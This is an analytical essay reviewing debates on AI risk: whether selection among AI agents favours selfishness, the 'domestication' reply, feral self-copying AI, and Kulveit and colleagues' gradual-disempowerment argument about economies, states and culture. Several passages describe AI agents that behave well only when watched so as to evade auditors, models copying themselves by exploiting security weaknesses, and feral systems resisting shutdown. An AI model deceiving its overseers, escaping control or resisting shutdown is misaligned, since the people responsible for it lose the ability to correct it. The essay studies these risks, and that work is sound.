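| 5 | 11% | 16% |
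| 10 | 6% | 19% |
| 15 | 3% | 30% |
| 20 | 1% | 50% |

The total share of loose agents falls for about six rounds. After that, the hidden agents more than make up for the loss of the visible ones, but operators who count only the loose agents they can see would still think the culling was a great success. The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. When people select against a trait they can only sometimes detect, they also select for versions of it that they can't detect.

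Hendrycks responds to the domestication argument that AI agents might deceive their breeders. A sufficiently intelligent agent could work out what people are selecting for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish agent that understood its situation would try to subvert its own domestication. But they think his argument may be circular, because an agent that deceives people in order to survive must already be selfish. A Darwinian explanation would also need agents to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against the change. They say they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

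The charge of circularity is less convincing if the deception requires no plan. In the example above, the two hidden agents don't have to want to survive. They may behave well under observation simply because their training rewarded good behaviour where someone was checking. Selection can then spread this habit like any other. The objection that hidden agents would have to build up undetected for a long time is harder to answer. If auditors found and removed more than one in six of them each round, the hidden agents would decline too. So the disagreement is largely about how good testing will be, which we can't learn from biology or from a general argument about markets.

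In the 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that current language models don't really deceive anyone. A moth with misleading markings deceives predators in a biological sense, because the genes for the markings spread when the trick works. He thinks a deployed language model has no such stake in whether its text deceives anyone. It produces deceptive text, as it can produce declarations of love, because people have written a lot of both.

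But a model's training can supply something like the feedback that Boudry finds missing. Training strengthens whatever behavior pleased the people grading the answers, as happens with sycophancy, and a developer may carry that behavior over to the next version. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who observes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems under pressure to survive. That counts against survival instincts in individual chatbots, but a tendency to mislead could still persist because developers reuse parameters and training procedures.

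### Whether markets select for safety

Consumers and regulators also select among AI systems, much as breeders select among animals. Hendrycks expects competition to push firms towards whatever works, but Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make a dangerous technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because engineering and regulation have improved. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 and exposed serious security failures at the airline, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also cite nuclear power. Early critics predicted that operators would cut corners to build reactors cheaply, but nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents.

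An air crash is hard to hide, and it harms customers who can switch to another airline. But if a marketing agent misleads Alder's customers about energy use, people may never find out. The history of aviation is therefore better evidence about AI failures that resemble crashes than about misconduct that improves the results managers see. Nuclear power is mostly evidence that regulation and public pressure improve safety. Boudry himself attributes its increasing safety largely to the public's fear of radiation, which he thinks has made the rules too strict.

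Boudry and Friederich discuss two differences between AI and these older technologies. Reactor engineers can plan for specific failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general AI system might cause harm in too many ways to list in advance. AI systems are also opaque to their makers. They agree that both differences make regulation harder, but they see no reason why either should favour selfishness. A system with many uses will have to pass many tests. Breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, and their choices were not blind, although their ignorance sometimes caused trouble, as when a new potato variety turned out to be poisonous.

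The potato example supports Hendrycks's argument more than those who use it allow. Breeders did not select for poison. It came with traits they wanted, and they discovered it afterwards. Farmers could then stop planting the variety. Whether people could withdraw a bad AI agent as easily depends on how much of a firm or a power grid already relies on it.

Boudry argues that no government wants weapons that turn on their makers. This gives governments a reason to select AI systems for loyalty, though not for kindness to anyone else. He is responding to the concern that rivalry between countries may be more dangerous than rivalry between firms, because armies care less about what consumers want.

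In *AI Survival Stories*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. One is that the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy us, perhaps because they are indifferent to people. They argue, however, that there will be strong selection pressure to design systems that aren't indifferent. They expect companies that develop AI workers to build loyal systems, which pursue the welfare of some people over others, and this could bring the systems into conflict with humans.

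Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, accepts that there may be pressure against indifference, but he finds no support for the further premise the argument needs, that systems which aren't indifferent will destroy humanity. He points out that nation states also plan far ahead and favour some people over others, and that this alone doesn't show they will wipe everyone out. He adds that if economic incentives discourage indifferent systems, they should much more strongly discourage systems that want to destroy humanity.

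Svarc is right that the extra premise needs a defence. But his point about incentives only covers dangers that buyers recognise and would suffer from themselves. A company would refuse to buy an agent that openly aimed to destroy humanity, but it might well buy one that served it reliably while harming its competitors' customers. Such an agent would be domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, and its owner would have little reason to replace it.

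### The biologists' warning

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, gave the argument new support. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI systems whose components and learning rules can evolve may soon emerge. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. In the paper's announcement by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller warned that evolving AI systems would be "particularly hard to control".

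Boudry replied in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer version of his essay, quotes the biologists' main objections to his work with Friederich. Breeders selected animals and crops for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which had little effect on whether people could control them. AI developers select for intelligence, and people can control other species because they are more intelligent. If an ability that affects control can evolve, control may weaken even though breeders never intended it to.

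Boudry answers that greater intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. For decades developers have selected chess programs for strength, and the programs now beat every grandmaster without having become harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves in a game, so it is weak evidence about systems that understand what they are and how they affect the world. Boudry and Friederich contrasted these two kinds of system in their earlier paper, and said that companies would have strong incentives to build the kind with that understanding.

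The biologists also think selection continues after a system leaves its developer. A company may select for docility, but the platforms that use its model may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries may select for offensive capability. Boudry replies that the platforms and adversaries are breeders too, and that anything harmful they produce is harmful in the way cigarettes are, because people designed it for profit. This is a good answer to the claim that the process is blind, but it doesn't show that the result will be safe, since AI systems that people had bred to be addictive or to attack others would still be dangerous.

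They also disagree about a recent technique called the Darwin Gödel Machine. It repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to make a modified version, and tests the result. As the agents get better at coding, they also get better at improving themselves. The biologists see techniques like this as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents produce further versions. He contrasts it with Tierra, a much older simulation in which programs competed for memory and processing time without human oversight and evolved parasites. Going by who sets the criteria, Boudry is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the technique also shows that a breeder may have little work to do, because a person can set a benchmark once and let many generations pass.

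The journal published a condensed version of Boudry's criticism alongside *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), which cites Hendrycks to support its claim that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss the problem about 90% of the time, and a company that ran a million tasks a year would have about 100 disasters.

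Boudry concedes that breeders of AI systems will probably see only surface traits, which carries some risk. He adds that the same was true of all breeding until recently. That history is only partly reassuring, because a flawed AI system, unlike a badly bred dog, could be copied to every household overnight.

So the biologists agree with Hendrycks's critics about the theory but with Hendrycks about the danger. They treat breeding and open competition as different processes, and Boudry notes that, unlike Hendrycks, they don't claim open competition has already begun. But they reject the idea that people are safe as long as they do the breeding. Their reply also rests partly on the precautionary principle and experts' shared intuitions, which may justify taking the risk seriously but don't show how close it is.

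### Who does the breeding now

The domestication argument depends on people deciding which AI systems come next. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI systems are taking over some of this work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic produced this estimate itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

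Even if Claude led the research on a new model, people at Anthropic could still refuse to release it. But developing a model involves many earlier decisions, such as which data to use, which training runs to continue and which test results to believe. If AI systems make more of these decisions, people may keep the power to reject a model but lose much of the knowledge they need to use that power well.

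Boudry and Friederich also consider AI systems that direct their own improvement. They expect such systems to plan their changes deliberately, perhaps with more foresight than people have ever had, so selection still wouldn't be blind. They suggest that natural selection may become less important on Earth as intelligence grows. Even if this is true, it may not be good for us. Dogs became gentle because people wanted gentle dogs, but an AI system directing its own improvement might select for other traits. Its preferences would also have to come from somewhere, which raises the question again of whether people can reliably choose good ones.

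A domesticated animal goes feral when it escapes human control and breeds on its own. AI systems would be feral in a similar sense if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such systems could be gravely dangerous, because after enough generations they might well seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich had disagreed about AI risk for years before writing the paper, and Boudry says each moved toward the other's view. He now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich worries about them less but still worries about other disasters.

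Someone still has to run a model after its weights are published, so publication alone doesn't free it from human control. Boudry compares the many people who would copy and modify the model to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who shaped older breeds without a central plan. These people may want different things, which could make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish in the same way. But nobody could recall a bad version once it was public, and a single careless or malicious owner could let it copy itself.

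Müller and his co-authors think the necessary abilities already exist. They cite research in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, and in which models copied themselves by exploiting security weaknesses. They regard these abilities as a precondition for uncontrolled evolution, not an example of it. A system that copies itself once shows that reproduction is possible, but natural selection would also require the copies to survive, vary and pass on their differences.

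Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He accepts the biologists' warning that attempts to eradicate them would favour those hardest to eradicate, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a long contest between feral systems and defenders, who would have well-behaved AI systems on their side. Computer viruses have existed for decades without causing a global catastrophe, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts.

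The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks because most viruses don't mutate, which is why Boudry and Friederich had classed them as marginal cases of evolution. Some alter their own code, but a hacker still has to invent most of the improvements, whereas feral AI agents might invent their own. Boudry acknowledges an exception to his other comparison, since early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AI would face stronger opposition than early humans did, because it would have to compete with domesticated AI.

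Regulators who wanted to keep AI under human control would need to know when people have stopped choosing which systems reproduce. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeding and open competition will be difficult to use in policy until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. An agent that rents a server and copies itself there before its owner can retire it has clearly escaped human control. But suppose Alder's purchasing agent tests possible replacements for itself, recommends one and drafts the order, and a manager who has never rejected its advice signs it. The manager formally controls the agent's reproduction, but it isn't clear whether the manager or the agent is doing the breeding.

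## Why economies and states have served people, and what automation removes

If Alder's managers could test every agent perfectly and kept only the honest ones, they would resolve most of Hendrycks's concerns, but Alder would still need fewer people every year. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, preprint version) asks what would then keep economies and states working for people they no longer need.

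### The six claims

Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Systems such as the economy and the state shape everyone's future. At present they serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems aligned both explicitly, by what they choose to do, and implicitly, by being needed.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
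4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment can spread, for example when a rich industry uses its money to shape the law.
6. If several systems drift at once, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

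This implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. It has never protected people much. Governments that depended entirely on human labour have still seized property, revoked rights and organised genocides. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that dependence on people left them with some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs.

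Much depends on whether explicit influence would weaken too. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. Officials, though, can count the votes of people whose labour nobody needs. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them. However, pensioners share the electorate with workers who expect to retire one day, and human officials and police officers carry out the results of elections. Nobody knows how well the vote would protect people if automation replaced those workers, officials and police officers too.

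### How people steer an economy

According to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, and pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century. People therefore supply most of the demand and much of the work. Alder's staff spend their wages on coffee, which gives farmers, lorry drivers and baristas a reason to provide it, and the baristas in turn buy lamps.

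People also steer the economy on purpose when they boycott companies, go on strike, buy products that match their values or avoid jobs in industries they dislike. Kulveit and his co-authors think these acts matter less than the many ordinary purchases and decisions at work that people make without trying to steer the economy. Automation could weaken both kinds of influence. A company whose products harm people could easily use AI workers, unions would lose leverage, and people without wages would have less to spend.

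However, the 70% figure includes all consumer spending, no matter who does it. If Alder's workers lost their wages and its shareholders spent the extra profit on yachts, consumer spending could stay at 70% of GDP while most people lost their influence over what firms produce.

Earlier machines didn't have this effect, because people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do and why. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in arguing that AI may be different, because it could also do the work that people would otherwise move into. This argument is a prediction about future AI, and it holds only if AI can do nearly all work. If people remain much better at even a few tasks that everyone needs, they may still earn a good living from them.

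Four pressures push firms to replace people with AI. The most obvious is competition, which Hendrycks also expects to push firms into giving agents more control. AI is also easier to expand. Training a good buyer takes years, whereas Alder can run another copy of a good purchasing agent for the price of the computing power. Regulation favours AI too, because employers must pay people a minimum wage, keep them safe and contribute to their social security, but have few comparable obligations for software. Expectations can add to the pressure. If people think AI will soon do a buyer's job, students have less reason to learn it and Alder has less reason to train them, so skilled buyers may become scarce before the agents are good enough to replace them.

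Governments could reduce the pressure from regulation by taxing labour less or AI more. Competition would be harder to deal with, but it favours AI only where AI does the job more cheaply, including the cost of its mistakes.

### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Wages might give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified curve inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Donghyun Suh. It shows what happens to wages as the fraction of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages grow at first, then collapse before machines can do every task.

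For example, suppose a lamp takes ten one-hour tasks to make, and Alder has 100 workers. If people do everything, they finish 10 lamps an hour. If machines take over five tasks, each lamp needs only five hours of human work, and the same staff finish 20. If machines take over nine, the staff finish 100, and each worker is ten times as productive as at the start. People are now the bottleneck, so Alder will pay a lot for their time.

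But finishing 100 lamps an hour takes 900 machines. If Alder has only 450, they can do the nine automated tasks for only 50 lamps an hour, so half of the workers have nothing to do on the tenth. Those workers have to compete with machines for the automated tasks or with their colleagues for the remaining one. Either way, wages fall, even though one task still requires people, because Alder no longer has to pay anyone much more than it would pay for an hour of a machine's time.

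More machines would make workers scarce again, so wages depend on whether firms build machines faster than they automate tasks. Once machines can also do the last task that still needs workers, building more machines no longer makes workers scarce.

This makes the argument hard to test early, because rising wages fit both the first part of the curve and the more reassuring view that AI will keep making people more productive.

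A collapse in wages might lead only to relative disempowerment, with people living comfortably on investments or government payments. But almost all economic activity might eventually go into projects like building vast computing facilities for calculations that no human understands or cares about. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends.

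Absolute disempowerment could happen through neglect, as well as through AI systems outbidding people for land and energy. If human customers became a tiny part of the market, firms might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. People could then run short of food even if other things, such as virtual entertainment, were still plentiful.

Both outcomes require people to lose their control over spending as well as their wages. If AI systems own nothing and faithfully serve their owners, people own the data centres and presumably have reasons for paying for them.

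### What governments need from their citizens

Governments depend on people too. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on their citizens. A government that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies, because their autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law.

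Taxes are one part of this dependence, and it weakens once a government lives on company profits instead of wages, as in Alder's case.

Governments have also served people partly because they need police officers and soldiers, who have friends and relatives in the population. If a government mistreats the population, its own forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons wouldn't refuse unless someone had designed them to, and AI surveillance could help the police stop a protest before it grew.

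Finally, people write, interpret and enforce the law. An official can overlook a missed deadline when enforcing it would be cruel, and a judge can read an unclear statute generously. If AI systems drafted laws and decided cases, this discretion might disappear, and the law might become too complicated for anyone to use without AI. But most people already need a lawyer for anything difficult, and a cheap AI lawyer that acted in their interest could make the law more accessible.

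Replacing soldiers looks more dangerous than replacing lawyers or taxpayers, because a government could do it while most people still had jobs. A ruler who no longer needed human soldiers would have much less to fear from taxpayers. At first, however, the people who commanded the machines would gain great power. To show that humanity as a whole would lose control, Kulveit and his co-authors also need to explain how those people would lose theirs.

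*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that governments will adopt AI because rival countries do, because it is more efficient than human administrators, and because AI officials wouldn't take bribes or build up power of their own. Many citizens might welcome the change. Crime could fall and public services improve, and elections would continue. But politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. This situation would be relative disempowerment. Disempowerment would be absolute if the state came to serve only its own survival and treated human involvement as a security risk, leaving citizens without basic freedoms.

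### What oil states suggest

Some governments already depend less than others on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government is funded largely by income from abroad, such as oil payments. Such a government can tax its citizens lightly, which gives them less reason to demand a say in how it rules, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and important families. Kulveit and colleagues think AI profits could have a similar effect.

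Political scientists disagree about how well oil wealth predicts unaccountable government. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that other differences between countries could explain this pattern. They tracked individual countries over much longer periods, often starting before oil production began, and found no general tendency for oil to make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil had hindered democracy only since about 1980. By then, many governments had taken over revenue that foreign oil companies used to keep.

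If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI profits depends on who gets them. Profits that went straight to a government would resemble oil revenue after 1980. If they went to foreign companies instead, the government might stay poor and still depend on taxing whatever its citizens earned. Existing institutions probably matter too, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

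The comparison with oil understates the danger in one respect, because even the richest oil state needs people as soldiers and officials, and advanced AI could replace them too. But many oil states became rich before they had strong democratic institutions, whereas several of the countries leading in AI already have elections, courts and many voters who would notice losing their income. The evidence from oil states therefore makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it would undermine an established democracy.

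### Living from shares or taxes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, makes the most direct objection to the economic argument. It accepts that people would stop earning wages but predicts that some would still own companies, land and machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running them. If they earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

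The author also suggests a way to keep people from depending on a government payment every year. The government could give everyone a sum raised from taxes on AI, legally require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns.

The author grants that all this points to a severe concentration of economic power, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. But the few people holding that power would still be human. The author guesses that outcomes in which everybody loses power, even though AI systems are aligned, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

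Kulveit argued in the comments on the post that it is hard to invest in the whole of an economy that is changing radically, and that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Taxes depend on the state too. The plan would therefore make people more dependent on the state at a time when it was coming to need them less.

The post's author answered that property already depends entirely on the state, so living from capital wouldn't change much. Another commenter, replying on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that people who lose their savings today can usually go back to work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right, and it applies to anyone who can't earn a wage, including the wealthy.

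Kulveit also doubted that formal rights would keep bringing real control. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in the thirteenth century, when the king had much control over the duties and could spend the proceeds. It still collects money in the king's name, but he has little to do with it. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew Louis XVI of France had been executed. The example shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that those who hold power would lose it without a fight.

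Kulveit and the post's author also disagreed about whose instructions a government's AI systems would follow. Kulveit expects them to serve the institution, in which case ministers would approve whatever the systems proposed. If the systems obeyed the president personally, that would be a dictatorship, which he thinks both the state and its citizens would resist. The post's author asked why officials who saw themselves losing control wouldn't change the systems' goals. Kulveit's answer would be stronger if he could say when that would become impossible. Officials can currently replace software they dislike, though this gets harder as more of the government's work depends on it.

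Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) had already developed the argument about investment that Kulveit relies on. Millidge compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed enormous investment, so in theory they were perfectly placed to stay dominant. But within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force at best.

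Millidge thinks this happened partly because factories replaced farmland as the most valuable kind of capital. Farmland gave predictable returns, while factories gave much higher ones and could multiply. Landowners could have moved their money into industry, but most of the growth went to new firms, and some needed so little outside money that their founders kept most of the gains. Investors today face the same difficulty, since an index fund, which holds shares in many established companies, doesn't include every start-up.

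Landowners also didn't know how much a factory on their land would earn, so they couldn't charge a rent that captured all of its profit. The industrialists kept some of the profit and reinvested it. Millidge expects independent AI agents to accumulate wealth in the same way, even if people own everything at the start.

The effect of this leakage can be large. Suppose people own the whole economy, which then doubles ten times. During each doubling, people keep half of the return on their capital, and the other half goes to AI systems, which keep all the returns on their own capital. Human wealth grows by 50% with each doubling and ends up about 58 times as large. But the economy is now 1,024 times as large, so people own less than 6% of it. If people lost only 1% of their returns, they would still own about 95%. Steady leakage does reduce the human share, as Millidge argues, but the rate of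 leakage determines whether people lose most of the economy after a few doublings or after more than a hundred.

Millidge thinks living standards could rise considerably while humanity's share of the economy shrinks, so his argument is mainly about relative disempowerment. He also expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, and the whole transition to take decades or even centuries.

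A bigger problem is that the industrialists who displaced the aristocracy were people, and wealth passing from one group of humans to another doesn't disempower humanity. To do that, AI systems would have to own wealth or spend it for their own ends, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is no competitive reason to let them. An owner can give an AI system complete freedom to make money and still keep what it earns. Millidge partly agrees, since he sees little direct economic incentive to build independent agents. He thinks they are more likely to arise by mistake, because hostile people build them deliberately, or because firms keep giving their agents more autonomy.

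The aristocrats also did better as individuals than as a class. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argued that many benefited from industrial reforms and some became industrialists themselves. People might likewise accept a smaller share for humanity because they personally became richer. This explains why there might be no resistance, but it also makes the outcome sound less disastrous.

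Millidge's remaining argument applies even if AI systems own nothing. Shareholders usually have little control over the companies they own, because managers know far more about the business and care more about each decision. AI managers would widen this gap, since they could work faster and in industries that investors didn't understand. People might legally own every company and have almost no influence over what they did. This argument is more convincing than the one about leakage. However, shareholders today mostly receive their dividends even when they know nothing about the business, so people can have little control and still receive a comfortable income.

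Equally good AI investment advice for everyone could stop humans' share of wealth from shrinking but leave most people no better off relative to the rich. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that if AI does all the work, including starting businesses, nobody can rise through talent or effort. If everyone also has an equally good AI investment adviser, all fortunes grow at the same rate and the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed. Those who got rich just before the transition, for example from shares in AI companies, would stay far ahead. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that the powerful would have less incentive to care about everyone else in a society with such a locked-in ruling caste.

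The ownership objection is therefore strongest against the claim that all humans would lose economic power. It is much weaker for a buyer at Alder who has no shares, because she would depend on taxes that other people had agreed to pay, and her income would be safe only as long as the owners and the government supported it.

### How far AI has displaced workers

None of this requires that displacement has gone far already, and the evidence suggests that it hasn't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no evidence of widespread job losses, using records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million US workers each month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

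Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and the declines are concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment is flat or rising. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

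This is roughly what one would predict from the argument about expectations. Firms can stop training beginners long before they can do without experts, even though they will need today's beginners as experts in twenty years.

But AI may not be the cause, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it is. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming, who thinks junior hiring started to decline about six months before ChatGPT and suspects remote work is a cause. A New York Fed analysis also found that firms are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

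The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) raises another doubt by reporting that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are considerably more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. A cause that affected both groups would explain this more easily. Such a cause wouldn't explain why young people in exposed jobs fell behind others their age, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find that gap after accounting for remote work, and it kept growing through mid-2026. AI may well be contributing, but nobody has yet worked out how much.

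Labour's share of income, a broader measure, has fallen to record lows in the United States. It was 53.0% in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. That share was 49.6%, which put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

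The three figures measure different things, so they don't show that labour's share has dropped from the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give. Small changes from one quarter to the next are also unreliable. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) gives the government's first estimate for the second quarter as 52.9%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gives a later estimate of 52.8%. Since 53.0% was a record low in the third quarter, statisticians must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

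The long-term decline in labour's share of income is clearer, but much of it happened before modern AI. Daily Sabah attributes it to weaker unions and to globalisation, which moved well-paid factory jobs abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent contributor. The decline complicates the claim by Kulveit and his co-authors that labour's share has been remarkably stable for over a century. It also shows that workers' share can fall for decades while the economy still depends on them.

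Workers have nevertheless become slightly better off, though they have lost ground relative to owners. Hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while productivity rose 2.1%. This resembles relative disempowerment on a very small scale, but income isn't the same as influence. Someone whose wages have barely risen can still vote, strike or leave for another employer.

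Employment figures could also overstate or understate workers' bargaining power. Alder might keep all 300 of its staff but stop listening to them, because everyone knows that agents could replace them within a week. Or it might keep only the ten people who do the one job no machine can do, and they could have more bargaining power than the 300 ever had.

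## How culture could stop depending on human minds

Workers have bargaining power because employers need them. Kulveit and colleagues think people have had similar influence over culture, because an idea could survive only if people remembered it, acted on it and taught it to others. They use "culture" to mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They reason about culture much as Hendrycks reasons about AI agents.

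### Ideas and their hosts

A cultural variant is one version of an idea or practice that competes with others, such as a recipe, a religious rule or a way of settling disputes. Selection can act on culture because culture meets the Lewontin conditions. Kulveit and colleagues, who take this approach from the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, call the people who carry a variant its hosts.

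Some variants spread because they help their hosts. A village that learns to store grain safely will have more surviving children to teach, and its neighbours will want to copy its methods. Others spread at their hosts' expense. A chain letter that threatens bad luck does nothing for its readers but frightens some of them into copying it.

If a cultural practice badly weakens a community, stronger neighbours may displace the community, and the practice tends to disappear with it. Kulveit and colleagues call this an imperfect guardrail against harmful practices. They add that harmful practices usually last because they also bring some benefit. People also steer culture deliberately, for example through schools, criticism and online content moderation.

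Alignment is harder to define for a culture than for an economy, because culture shapes what people want. If watching short videos makes people want more of them, the culture that produces them satisfies people's preferences very well. Kulveit and his co-authors acknowledge the problem but think we can still ask how a culture affects human welfare. That requires a standard of welfare other than what people want, and those who disagree about the standard will disagree about whether a culture has drifted.

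### How strong the old limit was

The guardrail has stopped many harmful ideologies and customs late or not at all. Vietnam invaded Cambodia and overthrew the Khmer Rouge after less than four years of their rule, which is roughly how competition between groups should work, but about a fifth to a quarter of the population had already died. Foot-binding crippled girls in China, yet it lasted for centuries, partly because it improved their chances of marrying well.

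Boyd and Richerson's own research suggests that competition between groups is slow. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), they and Joseph Soltis estimated its speed from records of conflict between small societies in New Guinea. They concluded that a single custom that benefits groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. If harmful customs disappear at a similar pace, competition between groups does little to protect the people alive when such a custom takes hold.

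Foot-binding ended much faster than that once campaigners and governments turned against it, which suggests that deliberate persuasion has done more than group competition to remove harmful customs in modern times. Group competition also needs rival groups, and a world that shares much of its media and technology has fewer independent cultures to replace one that fails. So part of the old limit may have weakened before AI arrived.

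But an ideology that killed or drove away all its followers would still have had nobody left to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues need only this weaker claim, since they say that dependence on people limited the harm and accept that people still suffered terribly.

### What changes when AI systems take part

Earlier technology changed how ideas spread without removing people from the process. A printing press could make thousands of copies of a pamphlet, but a person had to write it and others had to find it worth reading. AI systems can already write text and recommend it to readers, and they may increasingly read it too.

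Kulveit and colleagues expect this to favor ideas that AI systems easily understand, readily pass on or benefit from. Suppose Alder used to write its lamp descriptions for shoppers, but shoppers now send AI agents to choose their lamps. Alder then has a reason to write for the agents, and a description that people find dull may sell more lamps.

Culture could also change faster. A political campaign could generate thousands of versions of a message, test them on readers and use the most persuasive ones to produce thousands more by the next day. This could be dangerous even if people remained the only audience, because the campaign might discover which fears and prejudices are most effective to exploit before anyone learned to recognise the technique.

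The limit on how much a movement can harm its followers would weaken too. A movement with 1,000 followers might make such extreme demands that 40% of them leave or are ruined each year. If every ten followers recruit three new ones a year, the movement shrinks by 10% annually and has about 120 followers after two decades. If AI systems also recruited 200 people a year regardless of its size, the movement would instead grow towards 2,000 followers and stay there, losing 800 people a year and replacing them. A harsher version that lost 80% of its followers annually would settle at 400 instead of dying out.

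The numbers are invented. Somebody also has to keep those AI systems running, and if these operators could see the harm and cared about it, they could stop the recruitment. The limit on the movement's spread would therefore depend on the operators instead of the followers, and it would disappear only if AI systems kept spreading the movement without anyone's support.

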